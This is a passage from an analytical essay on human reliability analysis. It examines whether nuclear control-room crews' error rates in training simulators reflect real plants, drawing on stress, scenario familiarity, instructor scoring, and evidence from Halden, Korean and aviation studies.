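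Simulators can be stressful. According to the review *Too stressed to think?*, Barbadoro and colleagues (2023) found that stress in 148 medical students rose because they were in a simulation, rather than because the tasks were difficult. Some of that stress may come from being judged, which can be unpleasant even without danger. One Davis-Besse operator told the investigators that he felt more uncomfortable in the interview than he had in the pump room during the emergency.

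However, a measured difference in stress does not by itself show a difference in errors. In *Heart rate, anxiety and performance of residents*, a raised heart rate during a simulated emergency correlated poorly with both how stressed the doctors felt and how well they performed. *Relationship between acute stress and clinical performance in medical students* reports that, among 50 students in a simulation, those who felt more stressed had poorer technique. But struggling with the procedure may have caused some of their stress.

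### Do severe events need more time?

Designers of a safety system have to decide whether to automate an action or leave it to operators. In the 1970s, a group within the American Nuclear Society began to draft a standard for this decision, called N660. According to Bott and Haas, in *Safety Related Operator Action*, designers and regulators had often used a "ten-minute rule" that had no written basis. Under this rule, a plant's safety could not depend on operators during the first ten minutes of an accident.

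The N660 draft sorted accidents into three classes, from Condition II (fairly common and mild) to Condition IV (the rarest and most severe). The more severe the class, the more time operators were to have before their first required action, so that they could recover from their initial stress, work out what had happened and plan a response. If the action was needed sooner, the designer had to automate it. The drafters recognised that they lacked data to support any particular number of minutes.

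Beare, Crowe and colleagues (1982), in *Criteria for Safety-Related Nuclear Power Plant Operator Actions*, compared the draft's figures with the behaviour of 24 teams of operators. During their regular training, the teams faced up to ten faults each in a full-scope simulator of a boiling water reactor. The researchers measured response time, from the first sign of the fault to the team's first significant action, and estimated the time within which 95% of teams would respond.

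| Fault | Condition | Time allowed in the draft (seconds) | 95% of teams respond within (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turbine trip | II | 300 | 54 |
| Feedwater pump trip | II | 300 | 55 |
| Loss of shutdown cooling | II | 300 | 57 |
| Feedwater controller failure | II | 300 | 69 |
| Radioactivity in the cooling water | II | 300 | 297 |
| Condenser tube leak | II | 300 | 322 |
| Loss of condenser vacuum | II | 300 | 387 |
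| Loss of off-site power | III | 600 | 55 |
| Relief valve failure | III | 600 | 350 |
| Fuel damage | IV | 1,200 | 22 |

Response times did not follow severity, though teams responded fastest to the most severe fault. They were quick when an alarm was unmistakable and the required action simple, and slow when the signs were vague or they had to look for more information. For the relief valve, for instance, an operator had to leave the main control board and read a temperature recorder on a back panel.

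These results could mean that severe events do not slow operators down, contrary to N660's assumption, or that the simulator did not produce the shock. Beare and colleagues say that a simulator cannot duplicate the stress of perceived danger, and that their data provide "no evidence at all" on whether dangerous accidents are more stressful. They think the simulator reproduces almost all of the stress of the task itself, such as a heavy workload. But they doubt that stress rises with the severity of the event as it would in a plant, so they trust their times for Conditions III and IV less than those for Condition II. The anaesthesia results are consistent with this doubt, since the trainees' stress rose at the dangerous step only when the patient was real.

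The experiment might have missed a moderate shock even if the simulator had produced one. It included only one Condition IV fault and two Condition III faults, and response times within Condition II ranged from 54 to 387 seconds for reasons unrelated to severity. An extra 30 seconds would be impossible to see in that spread.

Shock could also cause errors without delaying the first action. Beare and colleagues counted how often teams omitted control actions that the procedures specifically required. The omission rates average 8.3% for the three faults in Conditions III and IV and 4.9% for the five Condition II faults with such actions. This fits the idea that severe events are harder to handle, but the whole data set contains only 33 omissions. The researchers suggest that teams may have responded to the most clear-cut faults from memory instead of consulting the procedure, which would have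 made omissions more likely.

Davis-Besse is some evidence from a real plant against a long period of shock. The shift supervisor corrected the mistaken button presses within about a minute. By 1:44, nine minutes after the first pump stopped, the crew had tried everything it could from the control room to restore feedwater and was sending people out to the equipment. But this was only one crew, and its troubles built up over several minutes, whereas a large pipe break would be sudden. Response times from more real events would help, but Condition IV accidents hardly ever happen.

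On this evidence, the assumption that shock delays operators for 10 or 20 minutes looks doubtful, but the simulator results alone cannot refute it. Allowing extra time may still be sensible for a different reason. The Davis-Besse supervisor hesitated over feed and bleed because it was costly and he had poor information about whether he needed it. How long such a decision takes depends on the cost of the action, and N660's classes leave out that cost.

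### Adding stress to the estimate afterwards

To account for stress, risk analysts usually start with an error probability for normal conditions and multiply it by a number for each performance shaping factor. These factors are conditions, such as stress, training or time pressure, that raise or lower the chance of error. SPAR-H, a method the NRC published in 2005, doubles the probability for high stress and multiplies it by five for extreme stress.

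The choice of multiplier can largely determine the result. Doubling the three failure rates in the feed-and-bleed case would raise the estimated probability of failure from 1.9% to 3.7%. Multiplying them by five would raise it to 9.1%, well above the highest simulator-based estimate, 6.1%.

SPAR-H's multipliers come largely from Swain and Guttmann's (1980) *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*. The handbook divides stress into four levels: very low, optimum, moderately high and extremely high. Operators perform best at the optimum level because both boredom and fear lead to mistakes. Swain and Guttmann describe their curve relating stress to performance as hypothetical. For extremely high stress, they assign experienced operators an error probability of about one in four, whatever the task.

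Swain and Guttmann's evidence for extreme stress came from outside the nuclear industry. They relied on a study by Ronan of emergencies in multi-engine aircraft and on experiments by Berkun and colleagues for the US Army. Berkun's team deceived soldiers into believing that they were in real danger, for example that their aircraft was about to crash, and then tested how well they carried out a task. The deception avoids the main weakness of a simulator, but few ethics committees would now allow it. The results also may not apply to licensed control-room operators, who are seldom in immediate physical danger, so the figure of one in four is an informed guess about nuclear crews.

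Even a well-founded multiplier would cover only the errors people make because they are frightened or overloaded, not a clear-thinking supervisor's decision to put off an expensive action. An analyst would have to estimate that kind of delay separately, from the cost of the action and the time available.

Multiplying a simulator error rate to account for stress may also count stress twice. In the boiling water reactor simulator, Beare and colleagues found that teams left out 5.4% of the required control actions, 18 times the handbook's general rate of 0.3% for steps in a written procedure. They suggest that features of emergencies such as stress and time pressure might explain the difference. If so, a simulator error rate already includes much of the effect of stress, and multiplying it by a further two or five would overstate the danger. The multiplier should cover only the fear that the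 simulator leaves out. We cannot estimate it from studies of real aircraft emergencies, because the crews were frightened and busy at the same time.

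## Practised scenarios and unfamiliar accidents

Crews in training mostly face accidents they have rehearsed, with procedures that fit them. A real accident may look like the rehearsed version, or it may include a failed gauge or a second fault that the crew has never met. In that second case, an error rate measured on the rehearsed version could be far too low, even if the crew were as alert and calm in the plant as in the simulator.

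### How accidents get onto the syllabus

Licensing rules determine much of what crews practise. In the United States, they list faults that operators must rehearse regularly, including loss-of-coolant accidents and loss of feedwater. Many of these are design-basis accidents, which designers must show the plant can withstand, usually assuming one initial fault and one further equipment failure. Engineers write the emergency procedures largely for the same accidents, so a trainer who picks one can run a session in which the procedure works and judge the crew against a clear standard.

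This is a reasonable way to teach, but it leaves gaps in the data. In *Informing HRA by Empirical Data*, Bye (2018) reviews experiments at the Halden Reactor Project, an international research programme in Norway. He says the situations that cause crews the most trouble are so rare that standard training programmes usually omit them, so systems that collect data automatically from training will miss them. In Halden's experiments, these situations typically involved several malfunctions at once, unreliable gauges that the procedures depended on, or circumstances that no procedure fully covered.

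In one set of these experiments, with American operators, crews that followed the procedures strictly generally did worse than the others. HuREX analysts count an error only if an operator departs from the written procedure, so they would miss a crew that went wrong by following a procedure that didn't fit the situation.

Unfamiliar accidents may also require different skills. Bye describes a Halden experiment by Braarud and Johansson in which crews that reasoned well together diagnosed complex accidents faster, but had no such advantage in the standard versions. The crews that do best in training may therefore not do best in a confusing emergency.

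### Simple and complex accidents at Halden

Halden's researchers ran simple and complex versions of the same accidents in a large experiment meant mainly to test methods of human reliability analysis. *The International HRA Empirical Study*, which the NRC published in 2014, reports the results. Fourteen licensed crews from one plant faced the scenarios on Halden's research simulator without knowing them in advance. Thirteen teams of analysts predicted the crews' performance without seeing it.

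The simple tube rupture set off radiation alarms almost at once. In the complex version a steam pipe broke at the same time, and the radiation signals that normally reveal a tube rupture were missing. The other accident was a total loss of feedwater. Under the procedure, crews had to start feed and bleed, the last resort, when the water level in two of the three steam generators fell below 12%. In the complex version two of the three level gauges stuck slightly above 12%, so a crew that relied on them would never have started. A weak pump also led crews to hope, wrongly, that they could restore the water supply.

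| Action | Crews failing, simple version | Crews failing, complex version |
|---|---|---|
| Identify and isolate the leaking steam generator | 1 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Cool the reactor | 1 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Lower the pressure | 1 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| Stop the safety injection | 0 of 14 | not tested |
| Shut off a leaking relief valve, indicator showing "open" | not tested | 0 of 7 |
| Shut off a leaking relief valve, indicator showing "closed" | not tested | 7 of 7 |
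| Start feed and bleed before the steam generators are dry | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| If late, start it within 25 minutes of their running dry | no crew was late | 0 of 7 |

Simulator problems reduced the loss-of-feedwater data to ten crews.

The complications made two actions much harder and left others roughly as they were. Cooling the reactor may have been easier in the complex version. In the simple version, four crews released steam so fast that an automatic system shut the steam lines, and three of them did not immediately understand why. In the complex version, the steam lines were already shut, so crews could not make that mistake. A single multiplier for "complex accident" would therefore be wrong for most rows in the table.

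Most of these failures were delays. Every crew eventually isolated the leaking steam generator in both versions. The researchers had based some time limits on what trainers expect, which is stricter than what a risk model requires. The seven crews that were late with feed and bleed started it between 4 and 24 minutes after the steam generators had run dry. The researchers estimated that core damage would begin after about 25 minutes, so none of these delays would count as a human failure event in a model that includes only failures to prevent core damage.

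Three of the ten crews started feed and bleed in time, but that count overstates their success. Two of them had unintentionally raised the pressure in the reactor, which is a separate reason in the procedure for starting feed and bleed. Only one crew worked out in time that the gauges were wrong and acted on it, and that crew had more time than most because it had been slow with an earlier step.

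### What fourteen crews can establish

In the simple tube rupture, one crew in 14 failed to isolate the steam generator in time, a rate of 7.1%. To see how far the true rate could be from that figure, we can find the range of rates that would make the result unsurprising. At the bottom of a 90% interval is the rate *p* at which one or more failures would occur only 5% of the time:

1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁴ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.4%

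At the top is the rate at which one failure or none would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)¹⁴ + 14*p*(1 − *p*)¹³ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 30%

The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4% to 30%, a range of about 80 to one. For the complex version, with seven failures in 14, the same method gives 26% to 74%, a range of less than three to one. Small experiments are therefore much better at showing that an action is hard than at showing how easy another one is. The observed ratio is seven, but the true ratio could be as low as about one or as high as about 200 if the two true rates lie at opposite ends of their intervals.

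Risk models often need probabilities of 1% or less. Researchers would need about 300 crews without a single failure to show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1%. The NRC therefore relied more on detailed accounts of what crews did than on failure counts, and used both to rank the actions by difficulty.

The analysts' predictions were a poor substitute for data on the complex accidents. For a single action, their estimates typically differed by a factor of ten to a hundred, even after excluding the most extreme ones. Many were too low for the hardest actions, and no method was consistently too high or too low. According to Bye, the teams that missed the difficult steps had not analysed the scenario closely enough, whichever method they used to calculate the probability.

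### The same test on a plant's own simulator

The Halden crews worked under some handicaps. They were used to panels of switches but had to operate the simulated plant from computer screens after a short course. Each crew had three people, fewer than the plant would have in an emergency. The operator who normally watches the water levels had to cover for an absent colleague, which may have made the stuck gauges harder to notice.

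A later American study removed these handicaps. *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014) reports on four crews of five operators who used their own plant's training simulator. None of the three crews that faced a standard tube rupture failed. When the tube rupture followed a loss of feedwater, three of four crews failed to isolate the steam generator in time. All four failed when the pumps that circulate water through the reactor lost their seal cooling. They had to stop those pumps and start a backup pump to protect the seals, while dealing with alarms caused by a failed electrical panel.

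These counts are so small that even three successes out of three are consistent with a true failure rate as high as 63%. But crews again did well in the standard accident and badly in complicated ones, so Halden's screens and small crews cannot fully explain the earlier results. Many of the analysts also underestimated the failure rate for the hardest action again.

All four American crews started feed and bleed in time, even though a false reading suggested that water was reaching the steam generators. If their true failure rate had been 70%, as observed at Halden, the chance of all four succeeding would have been less than 1%. However, their level gauges worked and they had 45 minutes. "Masked indications" is too broad a category to have a single error rate, because the rate depends heavily on which instrument is wrong and how much time the crew has to find out.

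### Knowing the scenario and having an easier one

The complex versions at Halden were both less familiar and harder than the simple ones. Familiarity and difficulty are separate effects, since a crew could know a hard scenario well or meet an easy one for the first time.

Some of the Halden results suggest that difficulty mattered more than practice. The crews practised tube ruptures twice a year but loss of feedwater only once every six years, normally with working gauges. None of the ten failed at feed and bleed in the simple version, so rare practice seems to have done little harm when the gauges and the procedure both pointed to the right action. In another example, the relief valve leaked by the same amount for all the crews, but the indicator showed it as open for half of them and closed for the other half. Clearer signs of the leak appeared only after the five-minute limit, so extra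 practice would have helped the second group only if it had taught them to distrust the indicator.

Korean data also show the effect of difficulty. Jung (2024), in *Investigation of Human Performance in Diagnosing Unexpected Events at Nuclear Power Plants*, studied 105 recordings of 12 crews in a full-scope simulator. After the reactor tripped, each crew checked the state of the plant and then used a flowchart to diagnose the accident. Jung found 15 errors, including 11 wrong diagnoses and four late ones.

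| Event | Sessions | Errors | Errors per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of coolant | 49 | 8 | 16% |
| Steam generator tube rupture | 31 | 4 | 13% |
| Excessive steam demand, such as a broken steam pipe | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Loss of all feedwater | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| Loss of all normal electrical power | 11 | 0 | 0% |

The two events without errors had plain symptoms, while the other three included versions with extra malfunctions. Average diagnosis time ranged from 320 seconds for loss of feedwater to 625 seconds for excessive steam demand. Jung plausibly attributes the errors and delays to complexity, but does not give separate results for the simple and complex versions of an event or say how often the crews had practised each one. The errors also do not quite count as failures, because the sessions were part of the official training programme and instructors stepped in when a crew ran out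 of time.

The best evidence on familiarity comes from aviation. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) tested 18 working Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic simulator. The events were a stall, wind shear close to the ground, and an engine failure on take-off, according to *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle, and surprise effects in the aviation context*. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, says that all 18 pilots responded correctly to every emergency presented as they had practised it, but that pilots frequently struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies came in an unfamiliar form.

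None of the 18 pilots failed the practised form, so its true failure rate was probably below 15%. An analyst who had seen only those sessions could not have predicted the results of the others. The same pilots flew both forms, so a lack of ability cannot explain the change. However, the new form also surprised the pilots and may have been harder to recognise. Geven points out that ordinary drills give pilots no practice in recognising the various forms an emergency can take. Control-room crews have procedures that guide them through the diagnosis step by step, so familiarity may affect them less, as long as the gauges are right.

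*Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity* cites a similar case in a real aircraft, the 2009 crash of Colgan Air Flight 3407. The crew met an unexpected stall and pulled the stick back, overriding the automatic protection, although stall recovery is a standard part of pilot training.

Whether familiarity or difficulty is responsible affects how researchers can collect better data. A simulator can reproduce a stuck gauge, so researchers can measure the effect of difficulty by running harder scenarios as often as they like. Unfamiliarity is harder to study because after one session the crew knows the scenario and may remember the answer instead of working it out. Researchers therefore get only one observation per crew for each unfamiliar accident, and may not get even that if the crew has heard about the scenario from another crew.

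### Crews at the plant have practised too

A defender of simulator data can reply that crews' familiarity with the scenarios partly reflects real conditions at the plant. If a steam generator tube breaks tomorrow, the crew on shift will have practised for it, perhaps within the past few months. Testing crews that had never seen a tube rupture would give too high an error rate.

This is right for accidents that follow the textbook. Training data might even understate how recently a crew would have practised before a real one. A crew that rehearses loss of feedwater every six years goes into each session six years after the last, whereas a real event at a random moment would come three years after the last session on average. Classroom lessons just before the session could reverse this difference.

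The reply is weaker for accidents that depart from the textbook. Let *q* be the share of real tube ruptures, say, that come with complications of the kind used at Halden. The error rate in the plant, leaving aside stress and the other differences, is then

*p* = (1 − *q*) × *p*(simple) + *q* × *p*(complex)

If *q* is 10%, the observed rates for isolating the steam generator, 7% in the simple version and 50% in the complex one, give an overall rate of 11%, about 1.6 times the simple rate. For feed and bleed, a true rate of 1% in the simple version would be consistent with the observed absence of failures in ten attempts. Combining that rate with the observed 70% for the complex version gives an overall rate of 7.9%, about eight times the simple rate, if *q* is 10%, and 1.7% if *q* is 1%. Even a small share of complicated accidents can therefore account for most of the errors in an action that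 nearly always succeeds in training.

Analysts cannot estimate *q* from simulator sessions, because trainers decide how many sessions have complications. Halden's complex scenarios are probably worse than most real complications. *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* describes some of the scenarios in the two studies as plausible but rare, with far more difficulties than standard risk models include. Analysts should therefore not take 50% or 70% as typical of real accidents.

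However, complicated accidents account for a larger share of the risk than of the events, so familiarity with a scenario is most realistic for the accidents that contribute least to the risk estimate. Designers have already shown that a plant can withstand the standard accidents, so core damage usually requires several things to go wrong. The Davis-Besse event, which involved several pump failures and poor water-level readings, was closer to Halden's complex loss of feedwater than to the simple one.

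### Why a syllabus average is not a plant average

Trainers decide how often to rehearse an accident based on what the rules require, how serious it would be and how much the crews would learn, none of which measures how often it happens. At the plant that supplied the Halden crews, the syllabus includes twelve tube ruptures for every loss of feedwater. An error rate averaged over all those sessions would give tube ruptures twelve times the weight of feedwater losses, however often each actually happens.

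Jung's figures show how much the average error rate can depend on the weight given to each type of accident, even when the crews and errors are the same. The data include 15 errors in 105 sessions, an average of 14%, but nearly half the sessions were loss-of-coolant accidents. If each of the five events counted equally, the average would be 21%, because the four sessions on excessive steam demand would have much more influence. The average would fall to about 2% at a hypothetical plant where loss of feedwater and loss of power each make up 45% of emergencies, loss of coolant 5%, tube ruptures 4% and excessive steam demand 1%.

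A risk model avoids this problem if it has a separate error rate for each accident, since it can multiply each rate by that accident's frequency. But few accidents are simulated in enough sessions to estimate separate rates, so SACADA's analysts pool similar tasks from different scenarios. The pooled rate then depends on how often the training syllabus includes each scenario, unless crews are equally reliable at all the pooled tasks.

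Analysts could reweight the sessions to match the frequencies in plant records, as pollsters do when a sample has too many old people. This works only if every group has enough observations. Three errors in four sessions on excessive steam demand are consistent with a true rate from 25% to 99%, and giving those sessions more weight would make the average less certain. If no crew has practised a combination of faults, there are no sessions to reweight. Bye concludes that such cases will continue to need dedicated research studies, and that analysts will still need a method for extending the results to accidents nobody has simulated.

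## Being observed and scored by instructors

Instructors score crews in a training simulator, and sometimes an operator's licence depends on the result. *Novices as models of expert operators* reports that after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the NRC required plants to have simulators for both its operating tests and regular requalification training. Crews therefore practise and take exams in the same kind of room, whereas nobody scores their work on an ordinary shift.

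Scoring can distort an error rate in two ways. Crews may behave differently when they are scored, for example by following procedures more strictly, speaking up for the examiner's benefit or worrying about failing. The scoring criteria also determine what counts as an error, and an instructor's checklist and a risk model can define errors differently. Analysts can correct the second distortion by rescoring the recordings. The first is harder to remove because the recordings show only how the crew behaved while being scored.

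### Procedures on shift and in the simulator

Policy response bias matters only if crews follow the rules less strictly at work than in front of an examiner. Carvalho, dos Santos and Vidal (2006), in *Safety implications of cultural and cognitive issues in nuclear power plant operation*, describe how far ordinary work can depart from the rules. They observed three crews in a plant's control room for 24 hours, during a shutdown, tests and a startup, and two more crews in a simulator for 16 hours.

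The crews in the plant often worked around their instructions. During one test the alarms sounded so often that the crew silenced the buzzer from inside the alarm cabinet, against the rules. After 20 minutes of discussion and a look at the engineering diagrams, a second crew decided to ignore an instruction to disconnect a pump electrically, because that would have meant repeating an eight-hour test from the day before. A third raised the reactor's power by 5%, which no procedure provided for, to see whether an oscillating signal would settle.

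In the simulator, a crew followed its emergency procedure exactly and set out to lower the pressure to 80 bar. The instructor interrupted the session and told the operators to check a graph of pressure and temperature first, which the procedure did not require. The operators saw the problem at once, but replied that they would be in trouble if they did not follow procedures.

Carvalho and colleagues did not count errors, and they compared different crews doing different work. Operators may well follow emergency procedures strictly in a real emergency too, since they expect to have to justify any deviation afterwards. The supervisor at Davis-Besse put off a step his procedure required, but one case is not enough to tell how common that is.

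The crews in the plant knew they were being observed. Up to four analysts stood in the control room, three cameras were running, and each licensed operator carried a recorder in his pocket. Observation alone did not make them follow procedures strictly, so the prospect of blame may matter more than the presence of an observer. However, Shirley and Smidts report that the camera was a significant distraction in 26% of the scenarios in the anaesthesia study by Hotchkiss and colleagues.

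Stricter compliance with procedures should reduce errors of omission in a simulator, but perhaps not by much in HuREX data, which exclude harmless omissions. Following them strictly can also increase failures when the procedure does not fit the accident, as the American crews at Halden showed.

### Check flights and anonymous audits

Airlines have more experience observing crews with and without a threat to their jobs. In a line check, an evaluator grades the pilots during a scheduled flight. In a line operations safety audit, a trained observer sits behind the pilots on a scheduled flight and records their errors without grading them. According to *Line Operations Safety Audits* (2006), guidance from the FAA, the American aviation regulator, pilots usually fly "by the book" during a line check, so their shortcuts rarely appear.

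*Line Operation Safety Audits (LOSA)* (Klinect, Murray and colleagues, 2003) traces the method to 1994, when managers at Delta Air Lines wondered whether crews used their teamwork training on ordinary flights. Line checks and simulator sessions showed whether pilots were proficient, but many managers thought these assessments didn't adequately show how crews worked together. Observers from Delta and the University of Texas then rode on more than 450 flights.

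The developers worried most that pilots would put on a performance for the observer. In the audits that followed, observers therefore record no names, dates or flight numbers, and most of them are ordinary pilots from the same airline. A crew can refuse an observer without giving a reason. Management and the pilots' association sign an agreement that the airline will not use the data for discipline. Klinect and colleagues know of no pilot disciplined by an airline over anything seen on more than 2,200 audited flights.

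These safeguards may fail if pilots do not believe in them. The FAA warns that pilots who think management is spying on them may respond with "angel" performance. It also advises airlines to wait at least a year after a major accident before observing pilots, because they would be too sensitive to observation sooner. An audit that the Flight Safety Foundation summarises gives the same reason for distrusting line checks: pilots can fail them, and so feel pressure to fake their ability.

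This evidence comes from experience and does not include error rates for the same crews under a line check and under an audit, which would show how large the difference is. Klinect and colleagues belong to an organisation that helps airlines run audits, so they are not neutral. But airlines would have had little reason to agree to such elaborate safeguards if they could already see normal flying in ordinary checks.

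Scored sessions may also hide faults in the procedures. In the FAA's example, if 5% of crews get a routine callout wrong, the problem may be those crews, but if 50% do, the problem is probably the procedure. If half of crews skip an awkward step at work but carry it out when an examiner is present, the error rate measured for that step in a simulator will be near zero.

### Graded and ungraded students

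Shirley and Smidts directly tested the effect of grading, using students on a nuclear operations course at Ohio State University. The students worked in two-person crews, with one reading the procedures and giving orders while the other watched the instruments and operated the controls. The data come from 41 simulator sessions with 30 students, nine sessions in 2014 and 32 in 2015. In 2015, each of eight crews had two ungraded practice sessions and then two graded ones as its final exam. Four of these crews faced only familiar accidents, which were tube ruptures and losses of coolant. The other four also faced complicated versions, such as a tube rupture with a broken steam pipe.

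After each session the students rated how real the simulator had felt, from "a college student in a simulator" to "an operator in a nuclear power plant". They also said which accidents they had expected and whether they worried about their grades. Shirley and Smidts measured how long the crew took to trip the reactor, and then how long they took to switch from the general emergency procedure to one for a specific accident. That switch marks the crew's final diagnosis, right or wrong. Each time was divided by the average for that scenario, so 1.1 means 10% slower than average.

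They analysed the results with a path model, a set of regression equations in which the outcome of one equation can be an input to the next. One equation estimates how grading changes the students' sense of unreality, and another estimates how that sense of unreality changes the time to trip. Multiplying the two coefficients gives the effect of grading on trip time through the sense of unreality. The equations also account for teamwork, quiz marks and the year of the course.

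A link's *p*-value is the chance of getting an estimate at least that far from zero if the link did not exist. To check the results, Shirley and Smidts drew 1,000 new samples from their 41 sessions, with repeats allowed, and fitted the model to each. About half of these fits worked. The last column shows how often the estimate from these fits had the opposite sign.

| Link | Coefficient | *p* | Opposite sign in new samples |
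|---|---|---|---|
| Grading → sense of unreality (five levels) | −1.12 | 0.046 | 0.5% |
| Sense of unreality → time to trip | 0.071 | 0.056 | 5.9% |
| False expectations (0 to 1) → time to trip | −0.493 | 0.116 | 7.0% |
| False expectations → time to diagnose | 0.421 | 0.103 | 21.9% |
| Worry about grades (three levels) → time to diagnose | −0.067 | 0.195 | 19.7% |
| Familiarity → false expectations | −0.119 | 0.233 | 6.7% |

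Grading made the simulator feel about one level more real, and each one-level increase was associated with a 7% faster trip. Together these give an 8% faster trip in graded sessions (*p* = 0.081), or about 42 seconds if the average is 530 seconds. Shirley and Smidts interpret this as a sign that grading counteracts cavalier behaviour.

A crew with the average level of false expectations, 0.14, would trip the reactor about 7% sooner but take about 6% longer to reach a diagnosis. This is plausible because crews trip the reactor after any serious accident, so expecting the wrong one still prepares them for that action, while the diagnosis depends on which accident it is. Familiar scenarios apparently produced fewer false expectations, but the paper describes its familiarity scale inconsistently, so the direction of that link is uncertain.

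The statistical evidence is weak. Shirley and Smidts began with every link that seemed possible, at least 56 of them, and removed the weakest until almost all the *p*-values were below 0.25. If none of the links were real, about 14 of 56 would pass that threshold by chance. The final model has 18 links, and six of them have *p*-values below the usual 0.05. Those six include none of the four links from a student's state of mind to a response time. Drawing new samples from the same 41 sessions does not fix this, because any accidental pattern in those sessions will reappear in the new samples.

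The design also makes the effect of grading hard to separate from that of practice. In 2015 the graded sessions always came last, when the crews had completed two more sessions. For the four crews with only familiar accidents, the exam repeated the same two accidents in reverse order. The students filled in the questionnaires after reviewing the session. Crews that had responded quickly may have felt more like real operators because they had done well, and students may have misremembered what they had expected once they knew the answer.

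Grading had no detectable effect on whether students worried about their grades, which is odd if grading works through fear of failing. Trip time was more clearly linked to teamwork, quiz marks and the year of the course than to the sense of unreality.

Shirley and Smidts present the experiment as demonstrating a method and do not expect the figures to hold for experienced operators. They calculate that 41 sessions gave only a 16% chance of confirming that a good model fitted closely, and they recommend about 300. Students also have no licence to lose and few habits of ordinary work to hide, so the experiment did not test for policy response bias. It measured speed rather than errors, and a faster trip affects a risk model only if the slower one would have been too late.

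As an illustration, Shirley and Smidts used the coefficients to predict how the same crews would do in a real control room. They assumed that everything would feel real, nobody would have false expectations and worry would be at its highest. The predicted trip was 7% faster and the predicted diagnosis 13% faster than in the simulator, although they note that operators are generally expected to need more time in the control room. Such an adjustment depends on guesses about the operators' state of mind in the plant, where nobody has asked them the same questions.

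### The stress of being judged

Being judged can also make people perform worse. In *Retention of a standard operating procedure under the influence of social stress*, Kluge, Silbert and colleagues (2019) trained 76 engineering students to start up a simulated waste-water plant. The start-up had 13 steps and a three-minute limit, and while doing it the students also had to remember to report the level of one tank every 50 seconds.

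Two weeks later the students came back to repeat the task. About half first did a mock job interview and mental arithmetic in front of two unfriendly judges in white coats, with a camera running. The others did similar exercises without an audience. Only the group that had faced the judges showed a clear rise in the stress hormone cortisol.

On the first attempt, the stressed students missed about 34% of the tank reports and the others about 17% (*p* = 0.024). The main task showed no significant difference. The gap in tank reports was no longer significant by the second attempt. Kluge and colleagues tested three outcomes and found an effect on only one, and its *p*-value is above the stricter threshold of 0.017 commonly used for three tests. The judges had also left before the start-up began, so the experiment did not test performance in front of an examiner.

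If the effect is real, it would be hard to see in a control room. Krois and Haas could not score much of their operators' monitoring directly, because an observer cannot rule out that an operator glanced at a display. A nervous crew could complete every action on the checklist and still watch the plant less carefully.

It is also unclear how much of this stress is specific to the simulator. Kluge and colleagues note that managers watch operators closely when a plant restarts, because they want production to resume. The superintendent at Davis-Besse was on the telephone during the emergency. A real crew may therefore feel judged as well, though no one is judging it at the quiet start of an event, when monitoring matters most.

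### Instructors' criteria and the risk model's

A training checklist and a risk model differ in their time limits and in whose performance they cover. The NRC licenses operators as individuals, so an examiner must decide whether each one is safe. Risk analysts need to know whether the crew as a whole acted in time. An operator who misses an alarm may fail the exam even if a colleague notices it and the crew succeeds.

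In their later experiments, Krois and Haas scored the same performances in several ways. For each task, they recorded whether the operator started it, how many steps were correct, whether the operator stayed within the plant's limits, whether the task succeeded and how long it took. They also measured the plant itself, for instance how long the water was too low in all four steam generators, and experts gave separate ratings. In an experiment with 20 crews, the task scores corresponded only to a limited extent with the experts' ratings.

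Krois and Haas suggest that licensing standards may push all crews so close to the top of the scale that their scores differ little. Experts may also rate crews by combining many impressions and comparing them with their own idea of a good response. Such ratings may be useful for training, but they are a poor basis for estimating error probability unless someone has shown that they predict failure of the required action.

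Suppose that 10% of crews fail an item on the checklist, that 10% of those crews also fail by the risk model's standard, and that 0.5% of the crews that pass the item fail by that standard too. The probability for the risk model is then

0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.005 = 1.45%

If scoring makes crews more careful and halves checklist failures to 5%, while the other two figures stay the same, the probability falls by only a third, to 0.98%. If the same drop in checklist failures comes only from fewer harmless mistakes, such as leaving out a formal announcement, the probability stays at 1.45%. An analyst therefore cannot tell from the checklist alone how much scoring has distorted the risk estimate.

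Instructors can also distort the error rate by helping the crew. After Carvalho's instructor told the crew to check the graph, nobody could tell whether the crew would have noticed the danger itself. An ATA paper on airline training recommends uninterrupted simulator sessions but accepts that the instructor may sometimes have to step in to meet the training objectives. In Jung's Korean sessions, instructors intervened when a crew ran out of time. Recording such a session as a success makes the error rate too low, and recording it as a failure can make it too high.

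It is safest to record that the crew had not acted by the time the instructor stepped in. Statisticians call this a censored observation and have standard methods for using it to estimate response times. If an instructor had prompted the late crews at Halden three minutes after the steam generators ran dry, analysts would have known only that the crews were late with feed and bleed, not that all of them would have acted on their own before core damage.

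Instructors can also give hints in less obvious ways than interrupting. At Carvalho's plant, the crew that raised the reactor's power first telephoned an instrument technician. In a simulator, such colleagues usually have to be played by an instructor, who already knows what the fault is. Analysts can look for hints in recordings of the calls, but the same instructor is unlikely to note them on a checklist.

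### Collecting data without a score

Shirley and Smidts suggest making studies truly anonymous to reduce policy response bias. The crew must believe during the session that nothing it does will count against it, so removing names from a database afterwards is not enough. The airline audits achieve this partly by keeping the observer separate from the people who assess the pilots. A nuclear plant could similarly ask outside analysts to run a few sessions whose results never reach its managers. Crews might take those sessions less seriously, so the analysts would have to watch for carelessness.

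No one yet knows whether licensed crews would make errors at a different rate in unscored sessions. Aviation has much of what a test would need. The FAA's *AC 120-35D* (2022) provides for separate simulator sessions for training and for evaluation, and researchers for the ATSB, Australia's transport safety investigator, have used the audit's method to record errors in 40 simulator training sessions. Using that method in both kinds of session, with the same scenarios and the sessions in random order, would separate the effect of evaluation from that of practice.

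Testing the effect of scoring on nuclear crews would be practical for errors on single steps. If scoring reduces an error rate from 5% to 2.5%, researchers would need about 900 opportunities for error in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A Korean training session yields about 265 observations, so a few dozen sessions might be enough, even though one poor crew can make many of the errors. A crew can fail a whole action only once per session, so the same test for those failures would take about 1,800 sessions, more than three years of SACADA's expected output.

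## Direct comparisons of simulator and plant performance

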